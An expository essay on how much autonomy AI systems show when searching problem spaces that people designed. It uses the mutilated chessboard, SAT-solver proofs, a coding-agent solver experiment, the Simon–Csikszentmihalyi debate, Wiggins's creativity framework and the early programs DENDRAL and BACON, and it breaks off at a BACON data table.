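# How much autonomy an AI shows when it searches a space that people built

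## What a search space is and which parts of it people supply

A computer program can find the law that relates a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year, but people chose the two columns of its data table. An early program called BACON worked from tables like this. The AI systems that had proved famous conjectures by 2026 mostly started from statements that mathematicians had written long before. In such cases the machine does something that would earn a person credit, but people have already chosen the problem and the terms in which it is stated. How much of the result should be credited to the machine depends on how much of the difficulty lay in making those choices, which varies widely between problems.

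### How a search works

Researchers in AI and psychology usually describe this kind of work as search. *AHA!* (Kaplan, 1988), a technical report on modelling insight, summarizes Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's account of it. The solver passes through a series of states, each a configuration of the problem. An operator, or move, turns one state into another. Heuristics, which are rules of thumb, help the solver choose among possible moves.

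The search also needs a start state, a representation (the variables or language in which a state is written), and a score, which is a test of whether one state is better than another or whether the job is finished. The start state, the representation and the moves together determine the problem space, which is everything the search can reach. A faster computer searches that space more quickly but does not reach anything outside it.

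### The mutilated chessboard

The philosopher Max Black posed a puzzle in 1946 that researchers in automated reasoning still use. Removing two diagonally opposite corner squares from an ordinary chessboard leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover them all?

When the puzzle is set up as a search, the start state is the empty board. The representation lists the dominoes laid so far and their positions. A move lays a domino on two free neighbouring squares, or removes one after a dead end. The score is the number of free squares, and the program stops when that number reaches zero or when it has no arrangements left to try.

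The board has 108 places where a domino can lie, which gives 2^108, or roughly 3 × 10^32, ways of marking each place as used or empty. Almost all of these have overlapping dominoes, and any sensible program skips them. A heuristic that always covers the square with the fewest options left cuts the work further. But no tiling exists, so the program has to rule out every arrangement, and the search is still very long even when it tries them in a clever order.

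Now look at the colours. A domino always covers one light square and one dark one, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. The two missing corners had the same colour. The board therefore has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no arrangement of dominoes can cover it. The whole search has gone, and what removed it was a property of the squares that the list of dominoes never mentioned. (Anyone who hears the word "chessboard" has half the answer already, since chessboards come coloured. "A grid of 62 cells" would pose the same puzzle without the hint.)

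People normally give machines the version without the hint. *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, by Heule, Kiesl and Biere, describes the usual encoding for a satisfiability solver, a program that takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and works out whether any assignment makes it true. The encoding has one variable for each possible position of a domino, and short conditions, called clauses, that require exactly one domino on every square. It does not include the squares' colours. The 2018 round of the solvers' competition included boards from 15×15 up to 20×20, and no solver managed the two largest within the 5,000-second limit.

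The proofs that such solvers do produce are enormous. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) reports a proof of more than 65 million clauses for the 20×20 board from Kissat, a strong general-purpose solver. Better engineering cannot keep the proofs small, because any proof of this encoding by resolution, the basic inference rule behind these solvers, must grow exponentially with the size of the board.

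Bryant and his co-authors then reintroduce the colours indirectly. Their proof sweeps the board from left to right and looks at the horizontal dominoes that cross from each column into the next. Each domino counts as 1 or 2 depending on the colour of the square where it starts, which the proof encodes as whether the row and column numbers add up to an even or an odd number. After the first column, the total modulo 3 must be 2, and every later column preserves it. The last column, which lacks the other corner, requires a total of 1, which is a contradiction. Proofs written this way stay under a million clauses up to a board of 140×140. The method can generate them beyond 1000×1000, although the checking software becomes impractically slow well before that. People, rather than the solver's inference rules, came up with the counters and wrote them into the proof.

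How much a representation helps depends on the moves the solver can make. Heule and colleagues point out that a formula can carry the colour information without any new variables if it keeps only the "at least one domino" clauses for squares of one colour and only the "at most one" clauses for squares of the other. This doesn't help a solver restricted to resolution, which just has fewer clauses to work with. But the problem becomes easy for a solver that can add up inequalities, because the 32 squares of one colour require at least 32 dominoes, while the other 30 allow at most 30. Whoever chooses the representation therefore also partly determines which moves will be useful, and vice versa.

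Heule and his co-authors found a second short argument that, unlike the human trick, doesn't use colours. Two horizontal dominoes stacked one above the other cover the same four squares as two vertical dominoes side by side, so a search can forbid the first pattern everywhere without losing any solution that matters. A similar swap lets it forbid a horizontal domino lying on top of two vertical ones. With both patterns forbidden, an ordinary solver finishes easily, and producing a proof for a 50×50 board took about a second.

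The credit for that argument is hard to divide between the solver and the researchers. The researchers first devised a proof system that allowed new kinds of clauses, which widened the search space. A modified solver then produced proofs containing a few strikingly short clauses of this kind. The researchers noticed them, recognized a pattern and worked out what it meant. They then wrote a separate tool to apply the idea at every position on the board.

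Paulson (1996) divides the work between person and machine more cleanly. Paulson wrote up the colour argument for Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs, and called the exercise "an object lesson in choosing a good formalization". Paulson chose the formalization, and Isabelle verified what followed from it.

### The six choices of the frame

The frame of a search consists of six choices: the question, the representation, the moves, the score, the data, and which outputs to report. The last is easy to forget because it comes after the search. A person or a machine can make any of the six.

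| Choice | When a person makes it | When a machine makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A researcher asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the board. | The program settles on this puzzle, with nobody having put it forward. |
| Representation | A programmer writes one variable for each domino position. | The program gives each square a colour, although no one listed colour among the variables. |
| Moves | A programmer allows laying a domino and taking it back. | The program adds a new kind of step, such as swapping two stacked dominoes for two upright ones. |
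| Score | A programmer counts bare squares and stops the search at zero. | The program drops that count and adopts another measure of progress. |
| Data | An experimenter picks the boards, or the columns of measurements. | The program picks the next board to try or the next quantity to measure. |
| Reported outputs | A researcher runs the program forty times and publishes the three best runs. | The program throws out its own weak results, by a rule it set, and submits the rest. |

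Many real cases fall between the two columns. If a programmer writes twelve representations and the program picks the ninth, the program has made a choice, but only among options the programmer wrote. It has contributed less than if it had invented the ninth representation, and more than if it had been given only one.

The table can be filled in for a recent system, using an experiment on the same chessboard puzzle. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, build a new solver for each family of formulas in a large benchmark collection, including a family of mutilated chessboards. The researchers set the question and the score, which was running time, with any failure counted as twice the 600-second limit. They also supplied the data, 22 chessboard formulas, and held back five of them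 for the final test.

The agent had to find the representation, but it had a good deal of help. The prompt named the family, told the agent to "recover the high-level mathematical problem", and listed approaches worth considering, including matching, flow and algebra. For moves, the agent could write any code it liked, except that in each run it had to express its proofs of impossibility in one format that the researchers had assigned, which determined the steps those proofs could contain.

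The results differed by format. With VeriPB, a format built for sums and inequalities, the agent's solver turned the formula into counting constraints and solved all five held-out boards. With DRAT, the clause-based format that Bryant and his co-authors used, it solved three by recognising the board and sweeping across it diagonally while recording dead ends. With a third format, DPR, it solved one. The best of four competition-winning general solvers solved two.

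DRAT allows counting, as the modulo-3 proofs show, but makes it laborious. The DPR result is odder, because that format allows the domino-swapping argument, which was already in print, and the agent's solver did not use it. Green and colleagues ran one agent per format, so luck may account for part of the spread. Still, the choice of format, which people made in advance and which looks like a technicality, coincided with the difference between one board and five.

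The sixth choice matters here too. For their overall results, the researchers kept whichever of the three solvers had done best on each family's training formulas, and they listed all three in an appendix. A reader who saw only the VeriPB solver would think the agent had mastered the puzzle, while one who saw only the DPR solver would think it worse than existing software.

### Two kinds of autonomy

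The agent had up to two hours of working time for each solver and could submit up to ten versions for evaluation, and nobody helped it. This is execution autonomy, which means working without human help once the frame is in place. Framing autonomy means setting or changing parts of the frame without human help. On the chessboard, the agent had some framing autonomy over the representation and the moves, but none over the question, the score, the data it received or the selection of results.

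A system can easily have execution autonomy without framing autonomy, or the other way round. A brute-force program that lays dominoes for a month without supervision has plenty of execution autonomy and no framing autonomy. A system that looked at the bare grid for a minute, proposed colouring the squares and then handed the problem back would show the reverse. The length of time a machine works alone is therefore a poor guide to how much of the thinking it did. Because the frame has six parts, framing autonomy is better reported for each part than as a single amount.

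Framing includes two distinct activities, problem formulation and problem selection. Problem formulation turns a vague concern or an anomaly into a definite question, with a representation and a score. For example, someone formulates a problem when they notice that dominoes never seem to fit on a damaged board and then ask whether 31 dominoes can cover its 62 squares. Problem selection is deciding which of many possible questions deserves the effort. A program that ranks a list of finished conjectures only selects problems. An assistant told to find out why an instrument gives noisy readings has to formulate the problem, but someone else selected it.

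Psychologists encountered a version of this distinction when they tried to extend the search account beyond puzzles. *Insight Problem Solving* (2012) contrasts insight problems with "move problems", which come with a clearly defined representation and a starting state. Design tasks seldom do. In *Knowledge and Processes in Design*, Pirolli (1992) includes finding and reformulating goals and generating a problem space among the processes of such ill-structured tasks. A solver can be excellent at move problems while someone else sets the goals and creates the problem space.

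### Why rediscovery is hard to interpret

Many tests of discovery programs use known results so that experimenters can check whether the program got the right answer. The drawback is that the program's builders already knew that answer when they designed the search space.

Suppose a programmer wants to see whether a program can find Kepler's third law, by which the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. The programmer will give it a table of distances and years, probably without the planets' colours or the number of their moons. The moves will include multiplication and division, because the law needs them, and the program will stop when some combination of columns is constant, because the law implies that one will be. If the first version fails, the programmer adjusts it and tries again, and the published account describes the version that worked.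 The programmer can do all this in good faith, but the program is still given the quantities to compare, which Kepler had to work out for himself.

When the search uses a language model, the answer can also come from the model's training data. Green and colleagues cut off broad internet access during their runs, but the model had already learned from a large published literature, and the colour argument has appeared in books and magazines for decades. They surveyed the solvers and found that the agents drew on known techniques and did not develop new algorithms. A perfect score on boards labelled as mutilated chessboards does not show whether the machine worked out that counting would help or remembered it.

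A failure is sometimes more informative than a success. If a program cannot reach a known result even with a frame that its builders shaped around the answer, it is unlikely to do better with a frame that nobody has tuned. A success needs further checks, such as adding irrelevant columns to the table, removing names that give the problem away, or asking how many set-ups the builders tried first. The builders' influence is less of a concern when a result is new to everyone, since nobody could have built the answer in, but an expert with a good hunch about where the answer lies can still choose a frame that leads there.

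Several kinds of evidence bear on the division of labour between people and AI. Some are theoretical arguments about whether posing a problem is itself a search over possible problems. For early programs, the evidence includes the code and the inputs their builders supplied. Controlled experiments change one part of a set-up and measure the effect on the result. Case reports reconstruct who contributed what to a particular discovery, often from participants' accounts. In a few trials, the AI chooses its own question. Capability evaluations test research agents, which are AI systems that use tools to plan and carry out many steps of a research project. When the evaluators supply the task and the score, these evaluations mainly measure execution autonomy.

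## Arguments from theory: is posing a problem a further search?

Herbert Simon, who helped create the search account of problem solving, argued for decades that posing a problem is also a kind of search. If he was right, a machine that searches well already has the basic abilities it needs to pose problems, and framing autonomy is the same process applied elsewhere. Otherwise, a machine could prove every theorem people gave it without getting any closer to asking a good question of its own. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi thought Simon's view missed what makes discovery creative.

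### Simon's case

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) starts with what people expect of a well-structured problem. It should have a definite test for solutions, a problem space and a set of moves, and the space should be able to represent anything the solver learns while working. If the problem involves acting in the world, the solver's model of the world should be accurate. All of this should take a practical amount of computing.

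Simon argues that neither theorem proving nor chess qualifies as a well-structured problem, though both look like standard examples. In theorem proving, a proof checker provides the test and the rules of logic provide the moves. But a person looking for a proof may also borrow an idea from an earlier proof, or reason about the logic from outside it, and the space of formulas doesn't contain this knowledge. Simon points out that a problem that is hopeless in its original space may be easy for a solver who can use knowledge from another one. (The mutilated chessboard fits this description well, with dominoes in one space and colours in the other.) In chess, nobody can compute the best move, so a program maximises a rough estimate instead, and each reply from the opponent changes what it has to work out. Simon concludes that problems in the world are ill-structured, and become well structured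 only while someone prepares them for a solver.

Simon's main example of how people solve an ill-structured problem is an architect designing a house. At the start there is no test for a good design, and no list could cover every material the architect might consider (Simon mentions ice and camel hides). But the word "house" brings to mind a floor plan and a structure, the structure brings to mind roofing and utilities, and the utilities bring to mind a heating system. By then the architect has a fairly definite problem, such as keeping the rooms at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside. At any given moment the architect is working on a well-structured problem, while continuing to recall new constraints, goals and options from memory.

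Simon turns this into a design for a machine that combines an ordinary problem solver with a recognition system. The recognition system detects familiar features in the current state of the work, retrieves related knowledge from memory and changes the problem space accordingly. Both parts were already known in 1973, so Simon saw no need for unknown processes to explain how people structure problems.

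Simon (1987), in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, applies the same idea to science. Scientists search among problems, representations and instruments as well as theories and experiments. One way they find a new problem is by being surprised while working on another. Simon's example comes from 1935, when as a student he looked at how Milwaukee divided its recreation money between maintaining playgrounds and paying activity leaders. His economics courses had taught him that the last dollar spent on each should bring the same return. Nobody in Milwaukee was making that comparison, and Simon couldn't see how anyone could. He began to ask how people decide when they can't do the calculation that economic theory requires, a question he was still working on in 1987.

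A program can reproduce this sort of surprise, at least in simple cases. Simon and Deepak Kulkarni had written one called KEKADA, modelled on the research of the biochemist Hans Krebs. It compares results with its expectations and looks for an explanation when they differ.

This is a strong argument because it replaces a mysterious talent with processes that a programmer can write down and test. In *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983) describe a 1958 hypothesis that creative thinking uses the same processes as everyday problem solving, and differs only in how vague the problems are and how persistently people work on them. They test it by specifying the processes exactly, giving a program the data that a historical discoverer had, and seeing whether it reaches the same discovery. Their program BACON did so for several laws of physics and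 chemistry.

A success of this kind shows that the processes are sufficient, which weakens the case for adding a special creative faculty. It doesn't show that the original scientist worked that way. It also supports only part of the thesis. Bradshaw and colleagues make clear that they mainly studied how to get from given data to laws, which leaves out gathering the data. Simon mostly relied on case histories, including his own, to support the claim that scientists also search for problems.

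Simon himself pointed out a gap in those histories. In most books, about half of the different words occur exactly once, a sixth occur twice and a twelfth occur three times, which fits the formula 1/(i(i+1)), where i is the number of occurrences. To explain this pattern, Simon imagined a book growing word by word. Whenever a word that has appeared k times appears again, it moves from the group of words with k appearances to the next group. He pictured the groups as pools in a cascade, each staying level because water flows in as fast as it flows out. He could then show that a word's chance of being used next must be proportional to how often it has already appeared. The algebra looks like ordinary problem solving, but Simon admitted that he had "not accounted at all for the cascade metaphor". The metaphor was the new representation, so his account was weakest at the step that matters most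 for framing.

### Csikszentmihalyi's objection

The two men debated this in a 1988 issue of the journal *New Ideas in Psychology*. Csikszentmihalyi's opening article claimed that finding problems sets scientific discovery apart. Liu (1996), a design researcher who tried to reconcile the two positions, lists three points in the case against Simon: finding the problem is the critical part of creativity; in real discovery the problem, the method and the answer are all unknown at the start; and the hardest part is recognising the answer and convincing others of it.

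The idea had come partly from an experiment with art students, which *The Creative Vision* described in 1976. According to The MIT Press Reader's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, some of the students treated the drawing task as a problem to solve, while others spent much of their time working out what their visual problem was. This difference doesn't show that the second group was doing something other than search, since they may have been searching among possible drawings before settling on one.

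Simon, replying in the same issue, accused Csikszentmihalyi of "glorifying unreason". He described creativity as problem solving "of a normal kind" and used Krebs to show how this could include choosing a problem. Krebs had a new academic post and needed a research programme, so his problem was to design one. He could use heuristics, such as exploiting whatever comparative advantage he had over other researchers.

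Csikszentmihalyi (2014), in *The Systems Model of Creativity*, reprints the rejoinder that closed the exchange. It includes the question of whether every academic who comes up for tenure will therefore formulate a creative problem, followed by the remark, "Wouldn't it be nice if that were true." This doesn't weaken Simon's argument much, because posing a problem could still be a search even if it often fails, as searches for gold usually do.

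Csikszentmihalyi makes better arguments in the rejoinder. He suggests that finding and solving problems may require unrelated or even opposite ways of thinking, and points to the many brilliant students who reach graduate school after 17 years of solving problems and then cannot come up with an interesting one for a thesis. If he is right, skill at solving problems is poor evidence of skill at finding them, which matters a great deal when judging machines. But he concedes that hard evidence was "still rather scant". Even if the two skills were entirely separate, Simon's thesis would hold, because Simon treats both playing chess and composing fugues as search, and those are separate skills too.

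Csikszentmihalyi also complained that Simon had stretched the definition of problem solving to cover the discovery of problems. This objection is central to the dispute because, if any process that ends in a new question counts as search, no observation could count against the thesis. To make a testable claim, Simon has to specify the space, the moves and the score, and then show that searching that space produces good problems. He had done this for finding laws in data, but for finding problems he had only KEKADA and some sketches.

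Researchers also disagreed about whether the early programs found any problems at all. Liu reports that Newell, Shaw and Simon credited their theorem prover, Logic Theorist, with "some power of problem selection". It worked backwards from a theorem, picked other statements from which the theorem would follow, and then tried to prove those. Liu answers that these were subproblems of a problem that someone else had supplied. Both descriptions are accurate, because the program chose its own subproblems while working on a problem that people had given it.

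In another essay in the same volume, Csikszentmihalyi compares BACON to a forger who reproduces a Rembrandt perfectly but does not change what painting can be, as Rembrandt did. The comparison is a good argument against inferring equal creativity from equal results. It is less fair as a description of BACON, which worked from columns of numbers, whereas a forger copies a finished picture. BACON's work resembles forgery only to the extent that its columns and heuristics already contained the answer.

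The common charge that the "real" work is over once a problem has been structured is true of only some problems. Against it, Simon could also cite his and Newell's observation that, if it were true, only the first problem of any type would be difficult, because the solver could reuse the same structure for the rest. Chess supports their argument, since a player who knows how to think about chess still finds the next game hard. But the mutilated chessboard is a counterexample, because anyone who has seen the colour argument can solve a board of any size in seconds.

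### Exploring a space and changing it

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes exploring a conceptual space from transforming it, which offers a way to describe the disagreement without settling it. Exploratory creativity finds new things that the existing rules of a style or theory allow. Transformational creativity changes the rules so that people can have previously impossible ideas. Boden also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them, as a rediscovery can be, from ideas that are new in history.

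Boden didn't say precisely which rules define a space. Wiggins (2006) set out to do so in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*. He begins with a universe, U, which contains every possible concept, finished or unfinished, including a blank one. He then defines three sets of rules: R determines which concepts belong to the space, T how a particular creator moves around it, and E which of the results are worth having.

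Applying R to the universe gives the conceptual space:

C = ⟦R⟧(U)

The double brackets stand for a function that turns written rules into a test. The test gives each concept a number between 0 and 1, and a concept belongs to the space if it gets at least 0.5. A second function carries out one step of the search. It takes an ordered list of concepts and returns the list to consider next:

c_out = ⟨⟨R, T, E⟩⟩(c_in)

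The search starts with the blank concept and applies this step repeatedly. E then selects the valuable concepts from all those the search has produced.

A small puzzle shows how the parts fit together. Someone arranges dots in triangles and counts them. A triangle with one row has 1 dot, two rows have 3, three rows have 6 and four rows have 10. The task is to find a formula for the number of dots in x rows.

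| Part | What it does | In the dot puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| U | Contains every possible concept | Every formula in any notation, including half-written ones |
| R | Defines the space | A formula may use x, the numbers 1 to 9, addition and multiplication, with at most four x's or numbers in total |
| T | Directs the search | Start with a blank page and try shorter formulas before longer ones |
| E | Picks out what is valuable | Accept a formula that gives 1, 3, 6 and 10 when x is 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

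These rules allow 408,210 formulas, counting different orders and brackets separately. A computer can quickly try them all, and none works. Any formula built from x and whole numbers by adding and multiplying gives results that are both odd or both even when x is 1 and 3, because 1 and 3 are both odd. The puzzle requires 1 and 6, so the answer isn't in the space and no choice of T can reach it.

If R also includes division, the formula x × (x + 1) ÷ 2 becomes legal, and it fits all four rows. In Boden's terms, changing R transforms the space, and finding the formula afterwards is exploration.

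T could also have been the obstacle. If R had allowed division from the beginning but the search had combined pieces only by adding and multiplying, the answer would have been in the space, but the program would never have reached it. Wiggins notes that keeping R and T separate lets us describe two composers who work differently within one style. In judging machines, we can use the same distinction to tell a program that needed a better search method from one that needed a different space.

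The final step in Wiggins's argument implies that posing a problem is a further search. Wiggins writes rules as strings of symbols in a language, so a program can search for a set of rules as it would for any other object. The universe of this higher-level search contains possible rule sets, and the search needs its own versions of R, T and E. Transforming a space is therefore the same activity as exploring one, but at a higher level.

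In the dot puzzle, the higher R might allow the original rules plus one more arithmetic operation. The higher T tries subtraction first and division second. The higher E accepts a rule set if the lower search finds a working formula with it. Adding subtraction expands the space to 1,368,310 formulas, but they all fail for the same odd-and-even reason. Adding division yields a working formula, so the program has changed its own frame without human help.

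But at the higher level, the program could only choose between two operations that somebody had listed. Another rule set would have worked with addition alone if it had let a formula refer to its own previous value. Each triangle is the one before it plus a new row, so the total for x rows is the total for x − 1 rows plus x. The program could never have found this, because the list contained only arithmetic operations. It would have needed a different higher-level R, which would have to be found at a level above that.

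The example also shows why the higher search can take a lot of computation. Testing one formula takes four small calculations, while testing a rule set means running an entire lower search. If that search fails, the rule set may be inadequate, or the search may just have run out of time. A scientist who gives up on a representation after a year of trying faces the same uncertainty.

The formalism does not make transformation a greater achievement than discovery within an existing space. Wiggins observes that a concept may be so hard to find within a space that discovering it matters more than many transformations do. Adding division to the dot puzzle, for example, is technically a transformation, but a minor achievement.

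Of the six choices in a frame, Wiggins's rules cover the representation, the moves and the score fairly directly. The question that started the search enters only through E, and the framework doesn't separately represent who gathered the data or which results they reported. *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity* extends the framework so that an unexpected result leads a system to form an intention to explore part of the space. This is close to Simon's wildflower picker, but with surprise as a formal part of the model.

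### The regress argument

If choosing a frame is a search, that search needs a frame too. Someone or something has to choose the second frame, perhaps by another search, which needs a third. A finite solver can't repeat this forever, so at some point it works within a frame it did not choose. Therefore no solver, including a person, is fully autonomous.

Simon's career fits the argument. He found his new problem in a budget that didn't match what his economics teachers had led him to expect, and he was looking at the budget because his professor, Jerry Kerwin, had a research project on school boards and city governments. Csikszentmihalyi, who agreed with Simon on little else about this question, argues more generally that the information that goes into a new idea existed in a culture's language and practices long before the creative person arrived.

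Simon's own work suggests two ways to resist the regress. One is that people adopt some frames without searching for them. The flower picker becomes interested in gold because something shiny catches the eye, not by choosing it from a list of possible interests. In the 1973 design, the recognition system can change the problem space in this way without any higher search. This stops the regress but leaves the conclusion intact, because the flower picker didn't choose to have eyes that are drawn to shiny things.

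The other is that levels can influence each other in both directions. When Newell, Shaw and Simon were building their theory of human problem solving in the 1950s, they had already decided to write it as a computer program, because the digital computer had just made this possible. (Gigerenzer and Goldstein call this "from tools to theories".) But the details of the representation changed as the theory grew, and Simon describes a continuing interaction between the two. A scientist who works like this for long enough could revise almost everything inherited at the start, one piece at a time. This is a real objection to picturing the levels as a ladder with a fixed top. The scientist still did not choose the starting point, though perhaps little of it survives.

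So the regress argument does establish that a claim about a program's autonomy must specify which choices it covers. Logic Theorist, for example, was autonomous in choosing its subgoals but not its theorems.

The argument does not put humans and machines on an equal footing, though people sometimes use it as if it did. Every level involves search, but some levels are harder than others. In the dot puzzle, the higher search had two options and the lower one had over a million. With the mutilated chessboard, the hard part was thinking of the colours, and little work remained afterwards. The argument also doesn't show that any existing machine works at the higher levels. We can describe choosing a research field as a search without any idea how to program it.

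It also leaves out the fact that, although everyone inherits a frame, some frames fit one particular answer much more closely than others. Kerwin did not know his student would arrive at a theory of limited rationality, so he could not have shaped the Milwaukee project to produce it. The builders of a rediscovery program know the answer in advance and can shape the program to reach it, which was one of Csikszentmihalyi's complaints about BACON.

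A rough test is how many other problems the same frame would help solve. Adding division to the dot puzzle would help with a huge number of other tables. Adding an operation that multiplies a number by its successor and halves the result would solve this puzzle and very little else. The program can still search for the formula "by itself" with either addition, but in the second case the programmer has practically written the formula down.

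### Judging what a problem is worth

Even if machines can search among possible problems, they need some way to tell good ones from bad. In Wiggins's scheme, E does this at the higher level, but Wiggins deliberately left the question of value for another time. The question didn't arise in the dot puzzle, because any rule set that led to a formula was acceptable. A scientist can't use that test, because a great many solvable problems are not worth solving.

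Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, believed that scientists recognise a promising problem through a sense of hidden order that they cannot fully put into words. The philosopher of science Thomas Nickles uses the term "heuristic appraisal" for judging how fruitful a problem or method is likely to be, as distinct from judging whether a finished claim is true. On this view, nobody can write down the score that Simon's account needs for a search among problems.

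Simon's view of reason is compatible with the objection. In reading notes on one of Simon's later books, Smus quotes Simon's description of reason as "wholly instrumental", meaning that it can help people reach their goals but does little to help them choose those goals. Search likewise needs a goal to be supplied. One could reply that a scientist's goals come from broader goals, such as curiosity or the wish for a career, but this restarts the regress with goals in place of frames.

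People's inability to state their criteria was a serious difficulty for the programs of the 1970s and 1980s, because programmers had to write each heuristic by hand. It is less serious for a system that learns from examples. Nobody can write down complete rules for recognising a friend's face, yet machines have learned to recognise faces. A system could likewise learn from a large record of past research which problems turned out well. Polanyi's observation therefore leaves open the possibility that machines can judge problems, but their judgement would have to come from something other than written rules. If it came from the record of past science, it would carry over the preferences of the people who made that record.

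The record may also be a poor guide, because people often judge a problem's value late and sometimes change their minds. Csikszentmihalyi cites the sociologist Augustine Brannigan on Gregor Mendel, who bred plants in the 1860s. Biologists who needed an explanation for discontinuous inheritance saw what his experiments meant for them only around 1900, and on Brannigan's reading the results had not had that importance before, even for Mendel. If this is right, nobody could have calculated a score in 1866 that captured the value of Mendel's problem. Csikszentmihalyi concludes that creativity lies partly in the judgement of other people. A more modest conclusion is that any human or machine that chooses a problem is forecasting its value, and that a fair test would compare their forecasts over many years.

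### Putting autonomy on a scale

Some researchers would like to answer more simply, with a number. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Ross King, who led the projects that built the robot scientists Adam and Eve, grades autonomy on six levels, from 0 to 5. As the levels rise, the machine eventually chooses its own questions instead of working on a predefined one. The numbering resembles the one for self-driving cars, where the passenger chooses the destination even at level 5.

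The survey also sorts systems into overlapping classes, which show more concretely what people still decide. A predictive model, such as one that works out the shapes of proteins, usually receives four of the six choices in the frame from people: the problem, the representation, the training data and an outside measure of success. A self-driving laboratory selects, runs and analyses its own experiments, but within a domain that someone has defined. An agentic scientific system plans and carries out research on a computer and may generate ideas of its own. King reserves the name "AI Scientist" for systems that combine forming hypotheses, testing them and revising them, "with a specified degree of autonomy". That qualification is sensible, because a system could do all three while working on a question somebody else set.

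King regards choosing the question as a hard part. He lists identifying questions that are important, and not merely tractable, among the strengths that human scientists still have over machines. Polanyi thought no one could spell out this judgement. King is describing the present and does not suggest that the limit is permanent.

Counting the possible arrangements suggests that one scale cannot adequately describe six separate choices. If either a person or a machine makes each choice, with none shared, there are 64 arrangements. A scale on which the choices pass to the machine one at a time covers only seven of them, from none to all six, and there are 720 possible orders for passing them over. Six levels are too few even for one such order, and the many cases in which person and machine share a choice add further arrangements.

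A scale could still work if machines tended to take over the choices in the same order. School tests rely on something like this. A child who can do long division can almost always add, so a teacher can learn a good deal from one mark. If every machine that chose its own question also chose its data and its representation, a high level on the scale would imply all the levels below it.

Existing systems are hard to rank on this ladder. The coding agent that built solvers for mutilated chessboards had considerable control over its representation and moves, but researchers supplied all of its data. A self-driving laboratory decides which measurement to make next, within a space of experiments that people have defined. Each system makes a choice that people make for the other, so neither is simply higher on the ladder.

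Kantosalo and Toivonen (2016) extend Wiggins's framework to people and programs that create something together. The partners either take turns changing the same piece of work or each do their own part of the task. Only a program that forms a complete creative system in Wiggins's sense can take turns, but an incomplete one can still do its own part. Applying this to research would mean listing which rules a machine has and which its human partners keep.

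A scale does make sense for a single choice. One could rank systems by their freedom over the question alone: some receive an exact question, some pick from a list, some find a question within a given field, and some choose the field. King's boundary between predefined and self-chosen questions belongs on this scale. Using one number for all six choices is a problem, because ranking the chessboard agent against the self-driving laboratory then requires deciding whether choosing a representation counts for more than choosing an experiment.

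## Inspection of early programs: DENDRAL and BACON

DENDRAL and BACON are early discovery programs that follow rules people wrote down, so a reader can read the rules to see which of the six choices people had already made. DENDRAL, a Stanford project that started in 1965, works out the structure of molecules. BACON, the law-finding program that Simon used to support his view of discovery, was first described by Pat Langley in 1977. DENDRAL's builders put in as much chemistry as they could get, while BACON's builders tried to leave physics out.

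### How DENDRAL works

DENDRAL helps chemists work out the structure of an unknown compound, meaning which atoms bond to which. It takes in a mass spectrum and returns a ranked list of structures that might have produced it. To make the spectrum, a mass spectrometer breaks the compound's molecules into electrically charged fragments and sorts them by mass. The resulting chart has a peak for each kind of fragment. *Data-Driven and Expectation-Driven Discovery of Empirical Laws* (Langley, Bradshaw and Simon, 1982) describes three stages in DENDRAL's process: planning, generating and testing.

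For example, a compound with five carbon atoms, twelve hydrogens and one oxygen can have 14 structures, counting mirror images as one. In the planning stage, the program looks for peaks in the spectrum that indicate familiar pieces. A strong peak at mass 31 suggests a carbon atom carrying two hydrogens and an OH group, because 12 + 2 + 16 + 1 = 31. If the program treats that piece as a single unit, only four structures remain. The generating stage lists all four. In the testing stage, the program predicts how each one would break up in the spectrometer, compares the predictions with the real spectrum and ranks the candidates. Planning saves little work here, but it matters a great deal for larger compounds because the number of possible structures grows so fast with the size of the molecule.

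People supplied nearly all of the frame within which DENDRAL searched. The generator relied on valence (the number of bonds each kind of atom can form) and on knowledge of which arrangements are chemically stable. Users could add their own constraints. The rules about how molecules break up also came from chemists, and getting this knowledge out of them was slow work. DENDRAL contributed a complete search, which is a form of execution autonomy. This was useful because a program that lists every plausible structure will not overlook an unfamiliar one.

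The same researchers then built Meta-DENDRAL to reduce their dependence on the experts. They gave it known compounds and their spectra, and it searched for rules to explain the peaks. Chemists had specified two kinds of event, a bond breaking and an atom moving from one site to another, and had supplied the knowledge that determined which events were plausible. The program worked out the conditions under which these events happen. For example, one rule might be that a bond between two carbons tends to break if one of them is attached to nitrogen.

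Meta-DENDRAL found new rules for three related families of organic molecules. DENDRAL could use such rules to predict spectra and rank its candidates, so one program had produced part of another's scoring method. This is a narrow kind of framing autonomy, because people had already decided what form a rule should take and which terms it could contain.

In *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, Alai reports an objection by the philosopher Donald Gillies that BACON found only laws that people already knew, while DENDRAL and similar programs produced new results. This is true, but the novelty of a result doesn't show who supplied the framework for finding it. DENDRAL gave chemists new answers using a framework that already contained a lot of chemistry. BACON's builders wanted to see how far a program could get with a few general rules.

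### BACON's route to Kepler's third law

Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give the three heuristics that BACON uses to relate two columns of numbers:

- If two quantities rise together, compute their ratio.
- If one rises while the other falls, compute their product.
- If a quantity stays nearly constant, propose that it always has that value.

BACON's builders invented three planets to demonstrate the program on Kepler's third law. Miller and Banerjee (2025) used the same planets when they rebuilt BACON in a modern programming language, in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*. D is a planet's distance from the sun, and P is its period, the time it takes to go round once.

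| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

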